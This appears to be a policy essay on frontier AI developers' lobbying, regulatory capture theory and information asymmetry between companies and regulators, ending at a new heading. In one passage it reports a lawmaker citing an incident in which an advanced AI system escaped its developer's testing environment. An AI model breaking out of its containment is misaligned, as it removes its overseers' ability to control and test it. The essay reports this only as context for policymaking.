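# The obligations of frontier AI developers when they shape their own regulation

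## How AI companies take part in making the rules that govern them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American examples, and Meta competes with them. Lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and several US states have begun to write rules for these companies, including duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The companies brief officials, comment on drafts and suggest wording, and they pay people to do this full time. Much of this is lobbying, which means direct contact with public officials to influence a law, rule or government decision. Lobbying is legal, and the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government.

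Lawmakers need a more precise definition of the companies they mean, and they usually base it on computing power. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is typical. It defines a frontier model as a large general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred million billion billion), and a frontier developer as, roughly, anyone who has trained such a model or started to.

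### From agenda to enforcement

Before a law is drafted or cut back, someone has to persuade officials that a problem calls for regulation or that an existing law goes too far. Executives testify, companies publish research and forecasts, and trade groups organise open letters. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, an adviser to the European Commission, named the EU's AI Act as a candidate for deregulation in a report on competitiveness. Less than two weeks later, Meta coordinated an open letter in the name of European businesses, under the slogan "EU needs AI". According to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. LobbyControl campaigns for tighter lobbying rules, so its language calls for some caution, but companies have long used this tactic.

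Elections also shape the agenda, because they decide who holds office. In the United States, the main vehicle for election spending is the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and similar groups ahead of the 2026 midterms.

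Next, a legislator's staff draft a bill and circulate it, a committee amends it in a session called a markup, and the chambers vote. Lobbyists meet the staff, point to clauses they think would not work, and offer replacements. Small changes to the wording or numbers matter a great deal. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts a developer in the "large" tier if it has gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in a defined class of expenditure. The "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenues and $10 billion in that expenditure, and each tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it. Raising one of those figures far enough would exempt a company from a set of duties without anyone having argued against the duties themselves. Changes to the definition of "catastrophic risk" could have a similar effect. The current definition requires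 at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, and the risk must be "foreseeable" and "material", terms that lawyers can dispute at length.

Outsiders can follow this process more closely for some bills than for others. A draft by Obernolte and Trahan was public by early June 2026, and a safety group promptly objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July. In a statement in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Peters, who had backed the first draft, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving it.

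In September 2026 John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. At least one lobbyist was taking part in the negotiations, although the bill had no public text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report, whose sources were two Senate aides, another person with knowledge of the negotiations, and that lobbyist.

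The House draft of June and the Senate bill both included preemption, in which a federal law or order displaces state laws on the same subject. Preemption matters to developers because the states acted first. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and the Illinois legislature has approved one. Federal drafters have borrowed freely from them. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the frontier provisions of a federal draft called the Great American AI Act closely track the state laws, down to most of the key definitions. A company that helps settle a definition in California law may therefore see it applied nationwide.

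In the European Union, the Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the laws, so companies approach it early. Before proposing the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package that would loosen parts of the AI Act and of data protection law, the Commission held five workshops that it called "reality checks". Of the 138 attendees LobbyControl counted, 114 were companies and 9 were civil society organisations. The officials therefore heard mainly from companies, although this does not prove that the companies wrote the package.

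Legislators often leave the details of a law to an agency. In the United States, the agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment, considers the comments, and issues a final rule with its reasons. People harmed by the rule can then challenge it in court. Anyone may comment, but a useful comment on how to measure a model's skill at cyberattacks, for example, takes engineers and test data, which a developer has. A developer can also ask to meet the officials who are reading the comments.

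Rules often rely on technical standards, which are written procedures for tasks such as assessing risks or keeping records. Committees of specialists draft these standards, and many of the specialists work for companies in the field, which pay for their time. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a standard the European Commission has accepted is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a committee largely works out what engineers must do to achieve it.

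A company can also make a voluntary pledge, alone or together with its rivals and a government, as in the White House accord of September 2026. Pledges are quick and don't need a legislature's agreement. They can also influence later law. Several developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before California required them, and by then the companies had done much to define what a safety framework looked like. A pledge can also be used to argue that a law is unnecessary.

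Companies also influence how rules are enforced. Agencies decide whom to investigate, what to demand and when to settle, and companies negotiate over these decisions, sue, or ask politicians to intervene. In an example from outside AI, LobbyControl reports that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen intervened in March 2026 to postpone a €1 billion fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the conduct of the largest online platforms. She reportedly did so to avert retaliation by the United States.

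### How much the companies spend

US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying every quarter, which gives a rough measure of how much they lobby. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a review of those reports by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

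Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying in that same third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The older companies still spend far more than the AI start-ups, though the gap is narrowing. The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. The figures for late 2025 come from *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (Axios, 2026), and those for the first quarter of 2026 from *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (Axios, 2026). Those for the second quarter come from *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) and, for Anthropic, from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

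| Company | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Google | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Anthropic | 0.84 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

POGO's percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while the company figures that Stan gives add up to $4.4 million, so the two counts must use different methods. Both show spending rising steeply. For 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* puts OpenAI's spending at nearly $3 million, up almost 70% from the year before, and Anthropic's at $3.1 million, up more than 330%. Anthropic spent more than that in the first six months of 2026.

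Eight large technology, AI and social media companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories* by Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) puts the total for eleven companies and their main trade associations at $41.8 million in the first half of 2026. By Issue One's count, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent and Meta, paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five of the 535 voting members of Congress. More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, according to a tally by the advocacy group Public Citizen, reported in Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026).

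Europe's figures are annual amounts that companies declare in a public register. The 23 biggest technology lobbyists declared €73 million a year as of May 2026, 57.8% more than in 2020. Meta declared the most, at more than €10 million, followed by Amazon with €9 million and Apple with €8 million. By comparison, Meta spent about $19 million on federal lobbying in the United States in the first nine months of 2026. LobbyControl, which compiled the European figures, considers the register unreliable because it suspects some large groups of declaring too little and found at least 16 entries that looked implausibly high. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) put lobbying spending across the whole digital industry at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023.

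All of these sums include lobbying on issues other than AI policy. Meta's lobbyists also worked on children's online safety and privacy, and OpenAI and Anthropic both lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. Other industries lobby on AI too. The Recording Industry Association of America, whose members worry about AI's effect on music, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, which Bloomberg Government ranked alongside Nvidia's spending. Such totals show how hard a company is trying to influence policy, but not what it wants or whether it got it.

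### Where the developers stand

The companies want different things from regulation. POGO notes that some of them favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, while the bill was still before the legislature. *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came to Washington a few years ago in support of broad AI regulation, but that the company now tries to avoid it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that aim to block state AI rules. Meta has opposed European regulation most openly. It refused to sign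 the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, and in a later lobbying paper it asked for a "complete overhaul of Europe's digital rulebook". Google signed the code but complained that it could slow AI development in Europe.

These companies differ in which kinds of regulation they support, so they can't be ranked simply from "for regulation" to "against". A company can want strict federal rules and no state rules, or compulsory transparency and no licensing, or government testing as long as its own staff run the tests. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, trace the industry's election spending to competing visions of the future. Those visions probably explain part of the disagreement, and commercial position surely explains another part. Officials can sometimes use the disagreement to check one developer's claims against another's,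 though this helps less where all the developers share an interest.

### Why governments ask them at all

If officials wrote the rules without the companies, they would lack much of the information they need. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do, how it tested them, which safeguards failed, and how much staff and computing time a proposed test would take. Very few people outside the companies know any of this, and almost no university can afford to train a model of the same size to find out.

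In supporting the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin cited a July 2026 incident in which, she said, one of the country's most advanced AI systems broke out of its developer's testing environment. The staff who built that environment are best placed to explain how such a thing happened. A legislator who wants a rule to prevent it from happening again has to talk to them and decide how much of their account to believe.

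Governments have started to build expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Commerce Department, already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that this cooperation is voluntary, so what the office learns depends partly on what the companies agree to show it. The main dispute in the Senate talks of September 2026 was over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models.

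The advice is useful, but the adviser has an enormous stake in how officials act on it. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, by Campaign Legal Center's figures, and a single threshold in a bill can decide which duties they bear. An engineer who tells a Senate aide that a certain test is unworkable may be right, or may be protecting a launch date, and the aide often has no way to tell. Most lobbying law covers what a company must disclose about such a conversation. It provides much less guidance on how the company should behave in it, which leaves open what a company owes the public when it advises on its own rules.

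## What regulatory capture is, and how it differs from legitimate advice

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Scholars have also defined it in other ways, and the choice of definition affects whether an AI developer can capture its regulator while giving honest advice, and whether lying to a legislature counts as capture.

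### How the idea developed

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" rather than mainly to protect the public. Governments can compel people, which companies may not lawfully do, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and price-fixing. He expected industries to prefer limits on new competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it.

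Stigler tested the theory on state limits on truck weights. In the early 1930s every US state had such limits, and railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucking. Across 48 states, he found that the limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks threatened the railroads less), and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. The railroads' influence was clearest in Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a truck a 14,000-pound load if it served one railway station, but only half that load if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Still, road quality is a public concern, so private interests do not fully explain even Stigler's own data.

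Stigler argued that industries succeed in shaping regulation because they contain few companies. He drew on the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. A few companies can organise around a rule that is worth millions to each of them, while each consumer loses a few dollars and has little reason to find out why. This can happen without anyone lying or paying a bribe. The phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in Stigler's article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

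Over the next decades economists built more detailed models of how a company might win over its regulator, which Dal Bó reviewed in *Regulatory Capture* (2006). In one family of models, a legislature cannot see a company's true costs and relies on an agency to report them, so the company gains if it can reward the agency for keeping quiet. Other models deal with jobs for former regulators, lobbying by supplying information, and threats. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, a later article, draws on Dal Bó to define capture as a process by which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that supervise them. This definition does not require harm to the public, so a company that manipulated an agency into a good decision would still have captured it.

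The models went well beyond the evidence, which Dal Bó himself called "scarce". The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought that scholars had used good stories in place of the missing evidence. One favourite is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, to a railroad president who wanted to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney advised against this because the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and because such a commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) observe in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it proves only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted capture.

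They ask for three things before anyone declares a regulation captured:

- a stated account of the public interest, specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, taken with that aim, and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss admit that this demanding standard will miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think over-diagnosis is the more common error. Stigler had advised scholars to infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. But nearly every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. For example, in 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers blamed existing stations that wanted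 to keep rivals off the air. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* finds no sign in the historical record that the stations applied improper pressure, and reports that every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is "weak" if the regulation's benefits still exceed its costs after the industry has bent it, so the public is better off with the damaged rule than with none. It is "strong" if the industry's influence makes the rule a net loss, so that repealing or replacing it would be an improvement. Suppose a testing requirement for AI models would prevent $10 billion of harm at a cost of $3 billion, but lobbyists get it weakened so that it prevents only $6 billion at the same cost. The public has lost $4 billion, but repeal would cost it another $3 billion. A finding of capture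 alone is therefore a poor argument for deregulation, although people often use it as one.

### Rules that keep rivals out, and rules that do too little

Stigler worried about companies that want more regulation. An industry that gets a licensing requirement can shut out newcomers and charge more, which economists call entry-barrier capture. Carpenter and Moss describe a second kind, corrosive capture, in which companies get a rule weakened, narrowed or left unenforced. One of their examples involves preemption, which is also a familiar issue in AI policy. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised, which removed rules without adding any. Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture is probably much more common now than entry-barrier capture, since most industries today face health, safety and environmental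 rules that they would rather not have.

The older worry still gets a lot of attention in arguments about AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes Stigler and warns that new technology laws will favour incumbents, because companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape them. Dickinson would rely on general law, such as tort and contract law, with very few statutes aimed at AI.

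*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on interviews with experts in early 2024. A majority were concerned that industry would secure weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold off competitors. One of the three, a think-tank economist, said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, since the price already keeps most people out. Another said that developers were not yet seeking such barriers because they had yet to build a successful business from their products. The second point was fair in 2024 but is much weaker now, given what OpenAI and Anthropic are worth.

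A single provision can also do both kinds of damage. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Such a law forces competitors to catch up at no new cost to the largest company, and it looks strict to the public without changing what that company does.

### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues count an outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and was caused by industry influence on policymakers. This excludes policies that fail without any company's involvement, as well as successful lobbying for policies that benefit the public.

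They then carried out 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with people who work on AI policy. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, a philanthropic foundation and several think tanks, four of them European. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed each of them a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The most frequent answers were:

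| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: meetings, dinners, briefings and other lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status: the deference officials show to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
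| Media capture: shaping news coverage | 7 |

Donations and gifts came up in four interviews. That number would surely be higher today, after the super PAC spending of the 2026 midterms. The figures show what a small, hand-picked group considered important, and an on-screen list of options may have reminded them of channels they would not have thought of themselves. The figures are therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for ranking the channels.

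Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring that capture has occurred while a debate is still going on, partly because the accusation is itself a lobbying tool. They doubt the sincerity of some companies and investors who have accused others of capture when the charge suited their own interests. They cite a study of taxis and ride-hailing in Boston, where talk of capture helped make deregulation respectable.

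Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are far more alarmed. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups, searched 100 news articles for them, and found 249 instances. The largest groups were attempts to shape public debate and "elusion of law", in which companies ignored existing laws or read them in self-serving ways. The most common argument in defence of such conduct was that regulation stifles innovation.

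Three-quarters of the articles came from Reuters and dated from around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The researchers and their colleagues had collected the other 25 from their own reading. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Lobbying is not rare, as the companies' spending reports show, but most of it takes place in private, and a news agency reports it only when someone finds out or a filing comes due.

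A count like this depends on which articles were included and who coded them. Reuters articles were eligible only if the headline contained a term from a list that included "antitrust", "CEO" and the names of several large companies, which must have raised the number of stories about companies in legal trouble. Two people read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped the labels they could not agree on. Some of the labels are also very broad. Overstating what a technology can do counts as a mechanism of capture, and so does a company's public complaint that the rules are unfair to it.

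The study shows that journalists have documented a wide range of tactics, and that public campaigns tend to appear in the same stories as quieter methods. Someone drafting disclosure rules could use its list of 27 tactics as a checklist. But each instance counted is a report of behaviour, and the coders did not have to establish that any policy changed, or that it changed for the worse. The count is therefore evidence about the industry's actions, but it does not prove the shift in policy that Carpenter and Moss's standard requires. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what it causes. They still urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, and the case for that has to come from other evidence.

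### Four cases

There are two broad ways to tell capture from legitimate advice. An outcome test depends on whether the company's influence on the rule left the public worse off. A process test depends on the company's conduct: whether it told the truth, including the awkward parts, whether it was open about what it stood to gain, and whether officials and other interested people had a real chance to check and answer it. The two conditions of Wei and colleagues form an outcome test. The definition taken from Dal Bó is close to a process test, and Carpenter and Moss combine the two by requiring both a harmful shift and intent. Four invented cases show where the tests give different results.

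**True advice that serves the adviser.** A bill would make developers repeat a series of biological-weapons evaluations after every software update. A developer tells the committee's staff that the evaluations take six weeks and that most updates cannot affect the results, and it provides data that a government laboratory uses to confirm this. The staff limit the requirement to updates that might matter. The developer saves a lot of money, the public loses nothing, and the advice passes both tests. Carpenter and Moss are clear that a benefit to industry is not by itself evidence of capture. The verdict would change if the developer had withheld two minor updates that did alter the results. Its statements would still be true, but by selecting the facts it would have moved towards information capture, which is control over a rule gained through the volume, complexity or selection of the information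 given to officials.

Suppose a developer sincerely believes that companies should have to report serious incidents, and it exaggerates the results of an internal experiment to frighten legislators into requiring this. The law passes and works well. There is nothing to object to under an outcome test, and Wei and colleagues would not call this capture, but under a process test the developer has done something seriously wrong. Saving lives would be some defense of the deception if the developer could have been certain that the law would do so, but it could not. The deception also took a decision away from elected legislators, who may have set the law's thresholds to fit a danger that did not exist. Once the exaggeration comes out, officials will have reason to doubt the next warning, which may be accurate.

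Honest advice can still lead to a bad rule. Legislators might ask a developer whether current models could run a cyberattack without human help. The developer shares all its test results, explains how uncertain they are, and says it doubts that the models could. The legislators leave cyberattacks out of the bill, and eight months later a new model proves able to carry one out. Read literally, both of Wei and colleagues' conditions for capture are met, because the outcome is harmful and industry influence helped cause it. But they also write that captured regulation "unjustly" puts private interests first, which probably excludes honest mistakes. Carpenter and Moss's definition clearly excludes this case, because it requires the company to knowingly push policy away from the public interest. Under a process test, the advice isn't capture either, but the test also covers what the developer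 does afterwards. The developer will learn that its advice was wrong before anyone else does, and if it then says nothing, its conduct is no longer honest.

**Strict rules often help both the public and incumbents.** A law that requires expensive safety testing before release can prevent real harm, but it also costs a start-up a far larger share of its budget than it costs Google. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how Sam Peltzman, an economist who built on Stigler's theory, came to a less absolute version of it after fifty years. Peltzman points out that drug-safety rules and the US banking reforms of 2010 can do good on balance and still favour large firms, which can better afford to comply.

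A regulator may favour large firms even if no one has influenced it. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) showed this with a mathematical model of drug approval in which no company has political power over the regulator. The regulator learns how dangerous a drug is from noisy trial data. Because approval is hard to undo, it waits until the gain from approving exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of waiting for more data. Companies that have submitted many drugs can still expect faster approval, even with a worse than average safety record, because the regulator knows them better. The first drug for a disease is also approved faster than later, better ones. A government office that had to clear AI models before release might well favour OpenAI and Google in the same way.

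An outcome test can in principle assess the strict safety law, but only by comparing it with the best available alternative. Perhaps a version with lighter duties for small companies, which the FRONTIER Act attempts with its revenue tiers, would have protected the public just as well. If the incumbent lobbied to have such tiers removed, the public has lost something even though the law does more good than harm, and Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture. A process test is easier to apply. It checks whether the company admitted that the rule would hurt its competitors more than itself, and whether those competitors got a hearing. Supporting a rule because it burdens competitors more is known as raising rivals' costs. Since motives are usually mixed, an open admission is about as much as one can ask for.

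### Why a company's duties concern its conduct

An outcome test is useful to a historian or a legislature reviewing an old law, but much less useful to a company deciding what to say at an upcoming meeting.

This is difficult partly because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what the regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve and got 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven, and some, such as innovation and community empowerment, can conflict. A company told only to seek good outcomes would be free to pick the goal that suited it, and most developers already believe, or say they believe, that their success is good for the world.

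It may also take years to find out whether a reporting threshold was too high, and by then the technology will have changed and several other factors will have affected the results. A duty that no one can check for years puts little pressure on anyone now. By contrast, an auditor, a journalist or a former employee can establish within months whether a company withheld a test result or told officials something different from what it told investors.

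A developer controls what it discloses and whom it pays, but not how a committee votes. It would be strange to blame it for a foolish law that it had honestly and openly advised against.

The outcomes a company expected also matter. Suppose a developer openly campaigns for an exemption and publishes its own researchers' prediction that the exemption will get people killed. It has deceived nobody, so a pure process test would let it pass, but few people would find its conduct acceptable. The duty therefore has to be mainly about process, with a limit on what a company may knowingly ask for.

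### When one side has most of the resources

In Stigler's account, industries win because their members are few, rich and attentive, and they would still win if every lobbyist told the truth. Wansley (2015), in the *Administrative Law Review*, divides this advantage into three parts. Members of a small group each have a lot at stake, so they organise more easily. Wealthy groups can afford more influence. Groups that return year after year learn the system, get to know the people in it, and can accept a loss now for a gain later. Frontier developers have all three advantages.

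Most lobbying on AI comes from industry. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. In the same year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials were with industry. Even if every company in those meetings was honest, the officials would have heard at length how a rule would burden developers, and much less about how its absence would harm everyone else. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing with the military over its own statistics, because the other side knows more of them and can always produce new ones.

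This is a serious objection, and it defeats any process test that requires only honesty. It is weaker against a test that also requires a real chance for others to check and answer, because that requirement isn't met if everyone else lacks the resources to do so. Moss and Carpenter list ways to provide that chance, including independent experts, programmes that represent consumers before an agency, and officials whose job is to argue against their own agency's view. Wei and colleagues would add technical staff for governments and independent funding for researchers and civil society groups.

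Most of these remedies are up to governments. A developer cannot fix the imbalance by declining to meet with policymakers, since its competitors would still meet with them. But it can avoid making the imbalance worse by not requesting a closed workshop when an open one would do, and by requiring the groups it funds to disclose that funding.

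## What happens when the company knows more than the regulator

A duty to advise honestly does little unless someone can check the advice, and often nobody outside the company can. In this situation, called information asymmetry, the company knows facts relevant to a rule, but the regulator does not know them and cannot easily check them. Since the early 1980s, economists have worked out that what a regulator can still learn from the company depends mostly on how far apart their aims are and whether the company can prove what it says.

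### Advice that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. One party with private information sends a message to another, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this "cheap talk" when sending the message does not directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot verify it.

Suppose a developer advises a regulator on how lightly to regulate a new AI system. Let t be the leniency the system deserves, from 0 (the strictest testing) to 1 (no special duties). The developer knows t, but the regulator knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The regulator wants to grant t, while the developer wants t + b, where b is the developer's bias and is known to the regulator. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the leniency it wants and the leniency granted,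 so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

Exact reporting cannot last in this setting. If the regulator believed every number, a developer with t = 0.5 and b = 0.05 would report 0.55. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.05, the developer would add more to compensate, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the numbers. Crawford and Sobel proved that the developer can still convey coarser information, in effect by dividing the scale into intervals and reporting only which one contains t.

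The regulator responds to each report by granting the midpoint of the interval, which is its best guess. For the reports to be believable, a developer whose t falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, or developers near that boundary would misreport. So the leniency it wants, the boundary plus b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the shortest has length x, their lengths add up to Nx + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since x must be positive, N intervals fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

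With b = 0.05, that expression equals 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four. The regulator can therefore believe at most three different messages:

| The developer's report | True value of t | Leniency granted |
|---|---|---|
| "This needs strict rules" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "This is somewhere in between" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "This is fairly safe" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The most favourable report, "fairly safe", is also the vaguest because it covers more than half the scale. An official who hears it learns only that the system is not in the lower part of that scale. The official learns a good deal when a developer calls for strict rules on its own system, because in this model the developer has no reason to overstate the need for them.

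A bias of 0.01 would allow seven messages, and a bias of 0.1 only two. At 0.25 or more, the regulator learns nothing by asking the developer. Three messages is also a maximum, and the developer may convey less. If the regulator has decided to ignore everything the developer says, the developer has no reason to say anything meaningful.

Even coarse advice helps the regulator, whose average loss is 0.083 with no advice and 0.016 with three messages. The regulator's distrust also hurts the developer, whose average loss is about 0.018 but would be only 0.0025 if it could bind itself to tell the truth. A company with a known bias therefore has a selfish reason to want outsiders to be able to check its statements, even if it describes a duty of candour as a burden.

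The same arithmetic gives limited support to self-regulation. If the regulator let the developer choose its own level of leniency, the developer would always pick t + 0.05. The regulator's average loss would then be 0.0025, much less than when it keeps the decision and asks for advice. The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that handing over the decision often works better than asking for advice when the two sides' aims are close, but the regulator has to judge correctly how close they are.

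Companies can also get caught lying, which the cheap-talk model leaves out. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) models the cases between lying without penalty and being unable to lie, and shows that a penalty for lying can make messages more informative. A developer faces such a penalty if it expects former staff to talk or expects to testify under oath.

The result about vague good news also depends on the company already knowing the facts. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies a sender that must spend resources to gather information and chooses what to find out. That sender always passes on everything it has learned, and its favourable reports can be more precise than its unfavourable ones. This is only partly reassuring, because the sender's bias affects what it investigates. For example, a developer could disclose all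 its test results but never test whether its model can trick people into revealing their passwords.

### Facts the company can prove

A company can prove some facts to a regulator, for example with a log of tests that the regulator's own engineers can rerun. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, analysed companies that can withhold such facts but cannot lie about them. They found that when a company stays silent, others assume the withheld facts are unfavourable.

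Suppose a developer has a safety score between 0 and 1 that it can prove, and wants the regulator to be as lenient as possible. If the regulator assumed that silent developers had an average score of 0.5, every developer with a higher score would publish it. The silent ones would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too, and so on down the scale. In the end the regulator assumes that any silent developer has the worst possible score.

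This works only if the regulator knows that the developer has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that otherwise those with bad results can stay silent. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that the developer ran the test. Developers that scored above one-third publish their results, and those that scored lower don't. The regulator cannot tell the low scorers from developers that never ran the test, so it treats every silent developer as if it had scored one-third. A developer that scored 0.05 therefore gets far more leniency than it deserves, while one that never ran the test gets less than the average system would.

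Lawmakers can remove much of this ambiguity by requiring every developer to run a named test and keep the results. Even if the law does not require publication, a developer that stays silent can no longer imply that it has nothing to report.

### When a second adviser helps

Officials often try to get around a biased adviser by asking another one. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), added a second expert to the cheap-talk model. Both experts know the facts, and the second speaks after hearing the first. Consulting both never helps the decision-maker if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. When experts with opposed biases can also rebut each other, the decision-maker may learn the whole truth.

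So a committee may learn little from a hearing with OpenAI, Google and Meta about a question on which all three want leniency. A developer that wants a stricter rule than the others is a more useful witness. Safety groups often have the opposed interest, but they usually don't meet the model's other condition, knowing the facts, because they have not seen the test results. Few people know the facts and do not share the company's interest. Most of them are former employees or outside evaluators to whom the company has given access.

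### When banks measured their own risk

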